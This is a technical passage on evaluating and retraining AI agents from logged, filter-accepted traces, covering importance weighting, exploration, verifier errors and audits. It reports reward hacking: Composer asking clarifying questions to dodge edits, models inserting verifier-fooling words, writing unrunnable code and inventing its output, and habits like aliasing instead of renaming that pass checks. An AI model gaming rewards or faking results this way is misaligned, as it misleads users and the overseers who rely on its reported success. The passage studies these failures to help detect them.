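Agents are harder to rerun. A coding task needs the repository as it was, with the same dependencies and tools. A task that involved sending email or changing a customer's account can't safely run twice. The user is also part of the environment. In their account of Cursor's Composer, Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer, and that simulated users introduce errors of their own.

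Shorter interactions are easier to replay. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from teams at Microsoft, describes a simulator that replays recorded editing sessions and prompts a candidate model for its next suggestion. A language model scores any suggestion that doesn't match one labeled by a person. These tests don't perfectly predict results with real users, so the teams also run randomized experiments in the live product.

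Those experiments show how much user feedback depends on things other than the model. When the teams kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that users had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22%. A developer who compared logs from before and after that change might credit the model with the improvement. The developer can avoid this mistake by collecting fresh traces from both models over the same period, with users randomly assigned to each.

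### Exploration traffic

Another way to fill a gap is to make the deployed system try the missing behavior on purpose. Suppose the developer serves the candidate model on a random 5% of requests and the old model on the rest. The combined log follows a mixture of the two policies, and the weight of any trace for evaluating the candidate is

w = π / (0.95 · π₀ + 0.05 · π) ≤ 1/0.05 = 20

The limit holds for traces of any length and, unlike clipping, adds no bias. It also keeps the effective sample size of a large log at 5% or more of the log's actual size. The old model's traces help only to the extent that the two models' behavior overlaps. If the models behave very differently, the old model's traces get weights near 0 and the candidate's fresh traces get weights near 20, so almost all the information comes from the 5% of traces that are fresh.

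This design covers only what the candidate would do. To learn about a behavior that neither model tries, the developer has to cause it, perhaps by instructing the agent to attempt an upgrade first on a random 1% of requests. An agent can't sensibly choose its output uniformly at random, the way Yuan chose among ten categories for bank messages, because random tokens make nonsense.

Exploration should focus on the behaviors missing from the log. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for actions it covers and explores online only those it lacks, and proves that this method finds an optimal policy with the minimum number of explorations. Suppose an agent has 20 ways to handle a request and the log lacks two of them. Getting 100 traces of each missing behavior takes about 2,000 explored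 requests if the agent chooses at random among all 20, and about 200 if it chooses only between the missing two.

With 100 traces, the standard error of a success rate near 60% is about 5 points. If the new behavior succeeds 40% of the time and the usual one 60%, collecting 100 traces of the new behavior causes about 20 extra failures. A recommender that fails suggests a film the user doesn't want to watch, but an agent with access to real systems can delete files, spend money or send a message that can't be taken back.

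Rare harms are the hardest to handle this way. If a behavior destroys data once in 500 attempts, a trial of 100 traces has an 82% chance of showing no damage, and a trial large enough to reveal the problem would probably cause it several times. Averaging in an off-policy estimate also obscures the harm, because one such failure in 500 attempts hardly changes the success rate.

Developers can reduce the harm from exploration by running it in a copy of the user's environment, limiting it to actions that the agent can undo, or asking the user to approve unusual plans. Each precaution changes what the trial measures. For example, a copy may lack the live data that makes an action fail, and users will approve some plans more readily than others, which adds another selection effect. It may be better to keep the agent from taking irreversible actions and accept the gap in coverage.

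Exploration also adds no new behavior to the training set if the filter rejects every trace of it. The developer then has to accept some rejected traces at random or check them separately.

### Retraining on live traces

Cursor avoids most reweighting by retraining its models every few hours, so the data comes from the current model or one very close to it.

In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

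0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful because bad suggestions interrupt people.

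But withholding also creates gaps in coverage. Once Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, users can no longer accept or reject them there, so the new data can't show whether a later version would do well. On-policy data covers only what the current model does, so frequent retraining can narrow the range of behavior unless some randomness remains.

Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, the reward is noisy enough that they need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They report that, in live comparisons, the retrained Composer 1.5's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

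Fresh data did not prevent reward hacking. Besides the invalid tool calls described earlier, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating easier to catch. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is a fair point about failures that users notice at once, such as getting a question after asking for an edit. But a user who asks for a rename and gets an alias may see the tests pass, accept the change and find the problem much later.

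RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the Tab loop in which the developer uses acceptance as the training signal, then deploys the new model if its acceptance rate is higher than the old model's. In the running example, every round of training would pass this test, because the acceptance rate keeps rising while the true success rate falls.

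Fresh traces make π equal to π₀, so the policy ratio is 1 and its variance disappears. The acceptance probability a(x, y) stays exactly as it was. If the filter still multiplies the habit's odds by 1.5 in each round, more rounds in a month simply mean faster growth:

| Retraining schedule | Rounds in 30 days | Habit's share | Acceptance rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 27% | 68% | 52% |
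| Weekly | 4 | 56% | 77% | 43% |
| Daily | 30 | over 99.9% | 90% | 30% |

The table assumes that each model imitates its accepted traces exactly, so it overstates what a small update would do. A model updated every five hours gets 144 small updates in 30 days. If each raised the habit's odds by only 1%, the habit would grow from 20% to 51% of traces.

Frequent retraining also lets a developer fix a known problem quickly, as Cursor did with the clarifying questions. But it is dangerous when errors take longer to find than the model takes to update. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result. If a fault in accepted code takes a week to surface, a model on a five-hour cycle will have been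 retrained 33 more times by then.

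## Why weighting cannot correct a filter that accepts bad traces

Importance weights and fresh traces change how often each behavior appears in a developer's data, but not what the filter recorded about it. If the filter accepted an alias in place of a rename, the log lists that trace as a success, and neither reweighting nor retraining changes that entry.

### The argument, premise by premise

Every weight described so far is computed from the probabilities that the target policy would produce a trace, that the logging policy would produce it, and that the filter would accept it. None of these is the probability that the trace is correct.

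False and true acceptances also have the same label in the log. As before, A is 1 if the filter accepts a trace, and let c be 1 if the trace did what the user wanted. A false acceptance has A = 1 and c = 0, but the log contains only A.

Now give the developer exact propensities and unlimited data, and let them estimate the performance of a policy π with A as the outcome. The weighted average converges to

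acceptance rate of π = success rate of π + rate of false acceptances − rate of false rejections

This is the acceptance rate that π would get if the developer deployed it, so the weights have worked as intended. But the developer wanted the success rate, and a larger log doesn't shrink the difference between the two rates.

In the running example, a policy that always used the habit would have an estimated success rate of 90% but a true rate of 30%. A policy that never used it would have estimated and true rates of 60%, so a developer who picked the policy with the higher estimate would get the worse one.

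Counterfactual risk minimization (CRM) doesn't prevent this. With 1,000 traces, the standard errors of the two estimates are about 6 and 2 percentage points, so CRM selects the habit for any λ below about 7. With 100,000 traces, λ would have to exceed 73 to avoid selecting it. A doubly robust estimate also fails if its prediction model learned from the filter's decisions, because the model then predicts whether the filter will accept a trace.

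Optimizing a weighted estimate therefore favors the behavior that the filter accepts most often. If the filter wrongly accepts so many traces that a bad behavior has the highest acceptance rate, better weights and more data only make the developer more likely to choose that behavior.

### When accepted errors gain ground

Moya and colleagues work out when this happens in reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The reward depends on p but not on q.

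For each group of responses, take the average gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the log odds of an accepted response being wrong change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

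The share of accepted errors grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The term with q always pushes the share up, while the other term can push it up or down. If the other term is negative, the share shrinks below some threshold and grows above it.

Their simplest case has one request and three possible responses, one from each group, with a separate parameter for each. The formula reduces to (1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response). If the model gives the correct response 30% of the time and the error 20%, the error's share of accepted responses falls, and if those figures are swapped, it rises. The verifier rewards both equally, but the update raises each response's parameter in proportion to its current probability, so the more probable response gains a larger share.

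A growing share of errors doesn't always mean worse performance, because acceptance may be rising fast enough to compensate. Correctness falls when

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

In the first round of the running example, acceptance rises from 66% to 68.2%, which by itself would add 1.8 percentage points to the true success rate. But the share of errors among accepted traces also rises, from 18% to 24%, which subtracts 4.0 points, so the true success rate drops from 54% to 51.8%.

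### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a developer will detect, from inside the training run, that the filter accepts bad traces. This holds even if the developer records every prompt, response and verifier decision, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares different assignments of correctness that fit the same verifier decisions. The running example has two such possibilities:

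| | Accepted | Correct, first possibility | Correct, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 180 of 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Without the habit | 480 of 800 | 480 | 360 |
| All | 660 of 1,000 | 540 | 540 |

In the first possibility, the true one, the habit succeeds 30% of the time and the alternatives 60%. In the second, the habit succeeds 90% of the time and the alternatives 45%, so a developer should want the habit to spread. The filter makes 120 false acceptances in both cases, and the log is the same.

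Moya and colleagues turn this into three results.

- **Detection.** Compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. Training starts from the same model and uses only the verifier's decisions, so with the same random choices it produces the same record at every step. Any alarm based on that record must go off equally often in both cases. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
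- **Identification.** Suppose the developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong. Take one assignment of correctness and reverse it for every accepted response. A monitor gives the same verdict on any particular response under both assignments, so under at least one of them it is wrong with probability at least one half.
- **Control.** Suppose a controller adjusts training to make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. If the two groups trade places, the record stays the same and so does the adjustment, which now makes correct responses less likely. No controller that uses only the record can guarantee success in both cases.

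More observations from the same verifier don't help, because both possibilities predict the same observations.

### How much the assumptions matter

These results are about guarantees, so a particular monitor may still work on a particular task, for example because the wrong responses there happen to look unusual. But the developer can't establish from the record that unusual responses are the wrong ones.

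The growth formula assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real optimizers don't provide. The three limits hold whenever training and monitoring do not depend on whether a trace is actually correct.

Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The monitor still fails without this assumption, because the pairs used in the proofs remain possible. Dropping it only allows more assignments of correctness, since some of the 340 rejected traces in the running example might also be correct. It also makes control harder, because a correction that reduces accepted errors could still lower total correctness by making the model produce fewer of the correct responses that the verifier was rejecting.

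A fixed verifier is a stronger assumption, because developers do add tests and replace judge models during training. Such a change helps when it adds knowledge about the task, for example when someone rereads the issue and writes a new test. Retraining a judge model on its own past verdicts adds no such knowledge.

The most important assumption is that no outside knowledge about correctness is available. An engineer who knows what "rename" means can tell from the text of the patch that adding an alias is not a rename. A language model that reads the trace may also detect this. Its verdict is then outside information, and is as reliable as what the model has learned about the task.

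Outside knowledge is sometimes easy to get. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes testing answer checkers by changing the meaning of a known correct answer. If the right answer is 12 and the checker accepts 13, it has certainly made an error, and nobody had to label anything. The method produced 307,420 verdicts across four checkers. But it needs a known correct answer, which most requests to a deployed agent lack.

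### Correcting by known error rates

The most direct reply to all this is that a developer who knows how often the filter errs can subtract the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work this out. Let ρ₀ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response and ρ₁ the probability that it rejects a correct one. For a response with true correctness c, the expected recorded reward is

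E[R | c] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · c + ρ₀

Solving for c gives the corrected reward:

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If the rates are right and apply to every response, the average of R̂ equals the true success rate. The rates are outside information, since someone had to compare the verifier with the truth to learn ρ₀.

The filter in the running example accepts 120 of 460 failures, so its overall false-acceptance rate is 26%, and it never rejects a good trace. Applying the formula to the two acceptance rates gives

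| | Acceptance rate | Corrected by the overall rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Without the habit | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The overall figure is now exactly right, but the habit's apparent lead over the alternatives has grown from 30 points to 41. The formula subtracts the same number from every acceptance rate and divides by the same positive number, so the corrected rewards rank the policies in the same order as the acceptance rates.

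The developer can't tell which behavior is better from the overall rate either, because the filter accepts 26% of all failures in both possibilities from the previous table. They need a separate rate for each behavior. The filter accepts 120 of the 140 failures with the habit, or 86%, and none of the 320 without it. The formula returns 0.30 and 0.60 with those rates, but somebody has to check the outcomes of traces with and without the habit to learn the rates.

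Cai and colleagues state this limit. Their method assumes that the verifier's error rates don't vary with the request or response, and they note that a phrase which fools the verifier violates this assumption. They cite tests in which GPT-4o, acting as verifier, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened by promising to solve the problem step by step. If the rates vary, they treat the correction as an adjustment for average error that leaves some bias.

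Cai and colleagues also propose a second correction that needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient by ρ₁ for accepted responses and by ρ₁ − 1 for rejected ones. These multipliers equal the recorded reward minus the constant 1 − ρ₁, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. Both corrections therefore change the size and noisiness of the training step, but on average they don't change which responses training favors. GRPO's usual normalization would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues bypass it, and some of the improvement they found may come from bypassing it.

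Their main experiments with a real verifier concern false rejections. A rule-based checker scored answers to mathematics problems, and a small language model rechecked a sample of the answers the checker had rejected. They estimated ρ₁ from the results and applied the second correction. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Checker alone | Checker and appeals | Appeals and correction |
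|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But the method assumes every answer the checker accepted is correct, so these results don't show whether it can handle false acceptances.

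Cai and colleagues came closer to this case by simulating verifier errors. When they made the verifier accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones at random, both corrections brought accuracy near that of training with true rewards. In a harder test, the false-rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But the false-acceptance rate was 20% for every format, so no behavior had the kind of advantage that the habit has.

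A verifier's error rates can also shift as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer who measured a false-acceptance rate of 32% before training could therefore have a rate of 83% afterward.

### Random and systematic errors

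Several studies have found that verifier errors do little harm when they are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response is correct. The expected reward is then a linear function of true correctness, as in the formula above, so the same policy maximizes both.

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the effect of a filter's errors depends on J, the probability of accepting a correct response minus the probability of accepting a wrong one. If J is positive, errors mostly slow training and leave its endpoint unchanged. If J is zero or negative, more computation won't help and may make the model worse.

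The running example passes this test easily. J is positive for the whole log (1 − 0.26 = 0.74), for traces with the habit (0.14), and for the others (1). Yet the habit spreads, because the filter accepts 86% of wrong traces that have the habit and none of those that lack it. J measures how well the filter separates right from wrong on average, so it does not capture the differences in error rates between behaviors that make a habit spread.

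Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such differences in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. They built specific errors into the verifier. Some versions made random mistakes. Others accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, or any response containing a chosen word. Training ran for 500 steps with 256 responses per step. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

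| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
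| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by a few points and OLMo's by somewhat more. Systematic false rejections mainly delayed learning, because the model could switch to a format that the verifier accepted. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic false acceptances caused accuracy to plateau or collapse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response earned the same reward, so the rewards no longer distinguished better responses from worse ones, and accuracy leveled off. When the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing "Certainly," the model added the word to ordinary arithmetic, much of which was correct. When the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing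 "python," the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*: how much better or worse the responses containing it were, by the true standard, than other responses to the same question. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. Four of them show the pattern:

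| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase associated with worse answers eventually led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase with nearly the same disadvantage disappeared and did no harm. The habit in the running example resembles the harmful case because it appears in 20% of traces, and those traces succeed less often than the rest.

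The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at first than when they accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The outcome also depended on how consistently the verifier accepted a wrong answer. When "python" earned a false acceptance 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was nearly normal.

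The plateaus and collapses recurred across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the team designed the errors and the task is simple arithmetic, so the experiments show what systematic errors can do but not how often real filters make errors this easy to exploit.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) identifies tests of office and app tasks that check whether the agent did what it was asked but not what else it changed. Used as a filter, a test that misses an unwanted deletion would miss it in every run. The paper doesn't measure how these tests affect training.

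Some apparent false acceptances are not real. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 cases in which a weak test suite rewarded a program that stricter tests rejected. Of these programs, 48% were verifiably wrong. The others failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as defects in the tests. An earlier version of the audit's criteria put the share of wrong programs at 69%. If the real bugs are too varied for a model to learn a habit from them, they may act like random noise, but a developer can't count on this without checking which traces the filter wrongly accepts.

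### Error measured through the verifier

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how a systematic error looks to someone who monitors a system through its own filter. The paper studies a cascade, in which a small model answers every question to save money, a verifier model checks each answer, and a stronger model replaces the answers the verifier rejects. The developer then trains the small model on the replacements so that it needs the stronger model less often.

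In their main run, Rajput and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the small model, GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers as the questions. Neither the verifier nor the training process had access to those answers. After each round, they compared the error rate according to the verifier with the true error rate. The verifier's figure stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

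This result comes from a single training run, so another random seed could produce a different path from 14% to 32%. The existence of a gap is better supported, because a version of the small model that received no training had a true error rate of about 13%, already 10 points above the verifier's 3%. Only the widening beyond that depends on the training run. The rise also has a different cause from the growth of the habit in the running example. The cascade trained on corrected versions of rejected answers, which damaged the small model with every teacher tested.

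Separate measurements, made without any training, show where the gap comes from. Rajput and colleagues define the *blind spot* as the share of the small model's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more likely to pass the verifier. With GPT-4o mini as verifier, the blind spot was 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion, with no clear further increase at 32 billion.

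A stronger verifier shrinks the blind spot but can also reject correct answers. On harder mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the blind spot from 42% to between 5% and 9%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. In a training filter, such false rejections would discard good traces, possibly more of some behaviors than of others.

### Several filters

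If one filter misses an error, another might catch it. Suppose the developer in the running example adds a second filter that catches half of the 120 false acceptances and rejects no good traces. The two filters together then accept 120 of the 200 traces with the habit. This 60% acceptance rate matches the rate for traces without the habit, so the habit stops spreading.

The second filter has to make different mistakes from the first. Rajput and colleagues simulated four verifiers with independent blind spots in a loop that did improve the small model. Requiring all four to accept an answer lowered the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it to 22%. However, using all four required four verifier calls per answer, and real verifiers are unlikely to be independent.

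Two checks by the same model are not independent. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself as when another of the models had.

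Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. If a second filter in the running example missed 79% of the false acceptances, the habit would still grow from 20% to 24% in one round, compared with 27% without the second filter.

Jin and colleagues had more success when they reduced the question to one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh copy of the model reported that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of false acceptances but also overturned 12% of correct ones. When filters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a developer still needs knowledge of the task to find out which.

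### Later outcomes

Reverts made a week later give the developer information that the filter didn't have. Suppose users eventually revert 40% of the bad changes in the running example and, for unrelated reasons, 5% of the good ones. They would then revert the changes from 28% of the accepted traces with the habit and 5% of those without it. That difference is a strong reason to look more closely at the habit.

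Dropping the reverted traces from the training set would slow the habit's growth without stopping it. The remaining set would have 129 traces with the habit and 456 without it, so the habit's share would still rise from 20% to 22%. Users would have to revert about 53% of the bad changes to stop that rise.

Reverts also arrive after the model has changed, and they depend on someone noticing the fault. Users find faults in code they run every day but may never find them in an error handler that runs once a year. A behavior whose faults stay hidden would pass this check as easily as it passed the first one. Later outcomes are therefore another filter, and their value depends on what share of each behavior's faults they eventually reveal.

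### Staying close to the base model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Moya and colleagues show what this guarantees. If training starts at the reference model with acceptance rate p₀, and the penalty has weight β, then along the exact gradient path

KL divergence ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

change in the probability of accepted errors ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

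In the running example, p₀ is 66% and false acceptances make up 12% of traces. With β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.034 and the share of false acceptances can change by at most 13 percentage points, so it could end up anywhere from 0% to 25%. The same bound applies to correct responses, so a penalty strong enough to contain the errors also limits improvement.

The penalty depends on the model's distance from the reference, regardless of direction. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, which preserves the relative probabilities of two accepted responses. If the model already favors the correct response more than the reference did, the penalty pulls it back toward the wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* recommends KL penalties for stability but finds that they can't make a misleading verifier useful.

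If each round of a deployment loop uses the most recently deployed model as the reference, the reference shifts as the habit grows, and each round allows a little more drift. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this, but a model held close to the original still shows the habit in about 20% of traces, and most of those traces fail.

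## Acceptance audits: checking a random sample of the filter's decisions

A penalty can limit how far a habit spreads, but measuring how often the habit fails requires checking outcomes against a better standard than the filter's. In an acceptance audit, the developer does this for a random sample of the filter's decisions. The check may be an engineer's reading of the change, a stricter test suite, or a stronger model's review. Because the developer knows each trace's chance of selection, they can also use the sample to estimate results for the traces that nobody checked.

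### Four audit designs

| Design | What the developer learns | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of accepted traces | The share of accepted traces that failed | 120 of 660, or 18% |
| Check a random sample of rejected traces | The share of rejected traces that were good | 0 of 340 |
| Let through a random share of what the filter would block | Outcomes that blocking prevents | Not needed, since the traces already exist |
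| Keep a random slice of each round's traces out of training and check it | How success and filter errors change between rounds | Success falls from 54% to 52% after one round |

Many audits cover only one kind of decision. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a check of 150 failing verdicts from five benchmarks for computer-using agents. Of those verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. Nobody checked the passing verdicts, so the benchmarks may still overstate the agents' success.

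False acceptances and false rejections can also offset each other in the acceptance rate. Let α be the share of failures that a filter accepts and β the share of successes that it rejects. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) implies that the acceptance rate overstates the true success rate when the true rate is below α/(α + β) and understates it when the true rate is above that value. In the running example β is zero, so the acceptance rate is always too high. If the filter also rejected 20% of successes, it would accept 55% of all traces, almost exactly the true success rate of 54%, despite making 120 false acceptances and 108 false rejections.

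Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, audited both acceptances and rejections. They trained models to disprove false mathematical claims and used a language model to write the verifiers, which are programs that check the answers. One team member judged 177 of the trained models' answers rather than reviewing the verifiers themselves. The verifiers were right about 99 of the 101 answers they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. Two errors in 101 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% among accepted answers, and the team acknowledges that a single annotator and a small sample give only a coarse bound.

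### Stripe's fraud filter

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, used a model to give each charge a risk score and blocked charges that scored above 50. If a fraudulent charge goes through, the cardholder eventually disputes it, but if Stripe blocks a charge, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent.

Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how Stripe trained a new model a year after deploying its first. The new model used the same features and algorithm but did much worse in both validation and production. Manapat says that fraudsters changing their methods could not explain such a large drop. The old model had been blocking the fraud that the new one needed to learn from. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, also says that models trained only on unblocked charges would "forget" how to detect fraud.

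Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the charges it would have blocked. Each of these stood for 20 charges, so it received a weight of 20 in training and evaluation. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures for a million charges:

| Risk score | Charges | Outcomes seen | Fraud seen | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
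| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model's precision, the share of flagged charges that are fraudulent, is 80%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it flags, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe could not have estimated either figure without the 5% sample.

Admitting a uniform 5% of otherwise blocked charges lets through too much obvious fraud. Stripe therefore made the probability of admission depend on the score, admitting many charges that scored just above 50 but perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. For every charge, it logged the score, the probability of admission, the original decision and the decision it carried out. By weighting each admitted charge by the inverse of its admission probability, the team could estimate the precision and recall of any new model or threshold from the same log, without running a separate live experiment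 for each.

When Stripe tracked these estimates over a rolling 90-day window, they jumped because a single charge with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the window. The charges were also not independent, since a fraudster whose card is declined often tries again. Manapat recommends randomizing whole payment sessions, so that the system either admits every attempt in a session or blocks them all.

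### What carries over to agents

The logging and arithmetic apply directly to agent traces, as does the advice about sessions. If an agent retries a failed task five times, the audit should include all five traces or none of them. Stripe also waited about 60 days for disputes to arrive before using recent charges, and an auditor of agent traces may have to wait for faults that take time to appear.

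Labels are harder to get for agents than for card fraud, because cardholders have a reason to report fraud, while an agent's users may never notice a faulty change. Letting a trace through the filter therefore doesn't produce a reliable label unless someone also checks the result.

Stripe uses the admitted items to train a classifier, which needs examples of fraud to recognize it, whereas an agent that learns by imitation would copy whatever the developer admits. In the running example, admitting 5% of the 340 rejected traces with a weight of 20 each would give failures as much total weight in training as admitting all 340 at a weight of 1.

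The largest difference is how much harm one admitted action can do. A fraudulent charge costs roughly its own amount, so Stripe can set a budget, and Manapat gives $10,000 a month as an example. Suppose a safety check blocks 2,000 of an agent's commands each month, and 1% of them would permanently destroy data. Letting through a random 5% would run 100 of these commands and destroy some user's data once a month on average. The estimate would still be poor, because in 37% of months none of the 100 commands would do any damage and the estimated harm would be zero.

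An auditor can often learn more by reading the blocked commands. As with exploration traffic, random admission makes sense only when mistakes do little harm and can be undone.

### Two estimates from the same audit

The developer in the running example has 660 accepted traces, of which 540 succeeded, but doesn't know the second number. Suppose each accepted trace has an independent 10% chance of an audit. Let mᵢ be 1 if the auditor checks trace i, and cᵢ be 1 if the trace succeeded. There are two natural estimates of the number of successes:

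counting successes: Σ mᵢ · cᵢ / 0.1

subtracting failures: 660 − Σ mᵢ · (1 − cᵢ) / 0.1

On average the auditor finds 54 successes and 12 failures, so both estimates average 540, but subtracting failures is more precise. A trace that counts as 10 with probability 0.1 and as 0 otherwise adds (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9 to the variance. Counting successes adds this variance for each of the 540 good traces, which gives a standard error of √4,860, or about 70. Subtracting failures adds it only for the 120 bad traces, which gives √1,080, or about 33.

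The difference comes from the number of audits, which varies by about 8 around its average of 66. If chance selects 76 traces with the usual mix, the auditor finds about 62 successes and 14 failures. Counting successes then gives an estimate of 620, even though the extra audits are not evidence of the traces' quality, while subtracting failures gives 520. The second estimate starts from the known total of 660, so the random number of audits affects only the estimated number of failures, which is smaller than the number of successes.

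Drawing exactly 66 traces removes the noise from a varying number of audits, so the two formulas always give the same answer, with a standard error of about 30. Multiplying 660 by the success rate among the audited traces is about as precise, even when the number of audits varies. The subtraction formula loses its advantage if more than half of the accepted traces are bad.

### Prediction-powered inference

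Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop the same idea for any machine-learning prediction. A scientist has trusted measurements for n items and cheap predictions for those items and for N others. The estimate of the average outcome is

average prediction on the N items − average of (prediction − outcome) on the n items

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In an audit, the filter's verdict is the prediction and the auditor's verdict is the trusted measurement. The doubly robust estimator described earlier has the same structure. Because the developer sets the sampling probabilities in an audit, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the filter is.

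The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 · √( variance of (prediction − outcome) / n + variance of the predictions / N )

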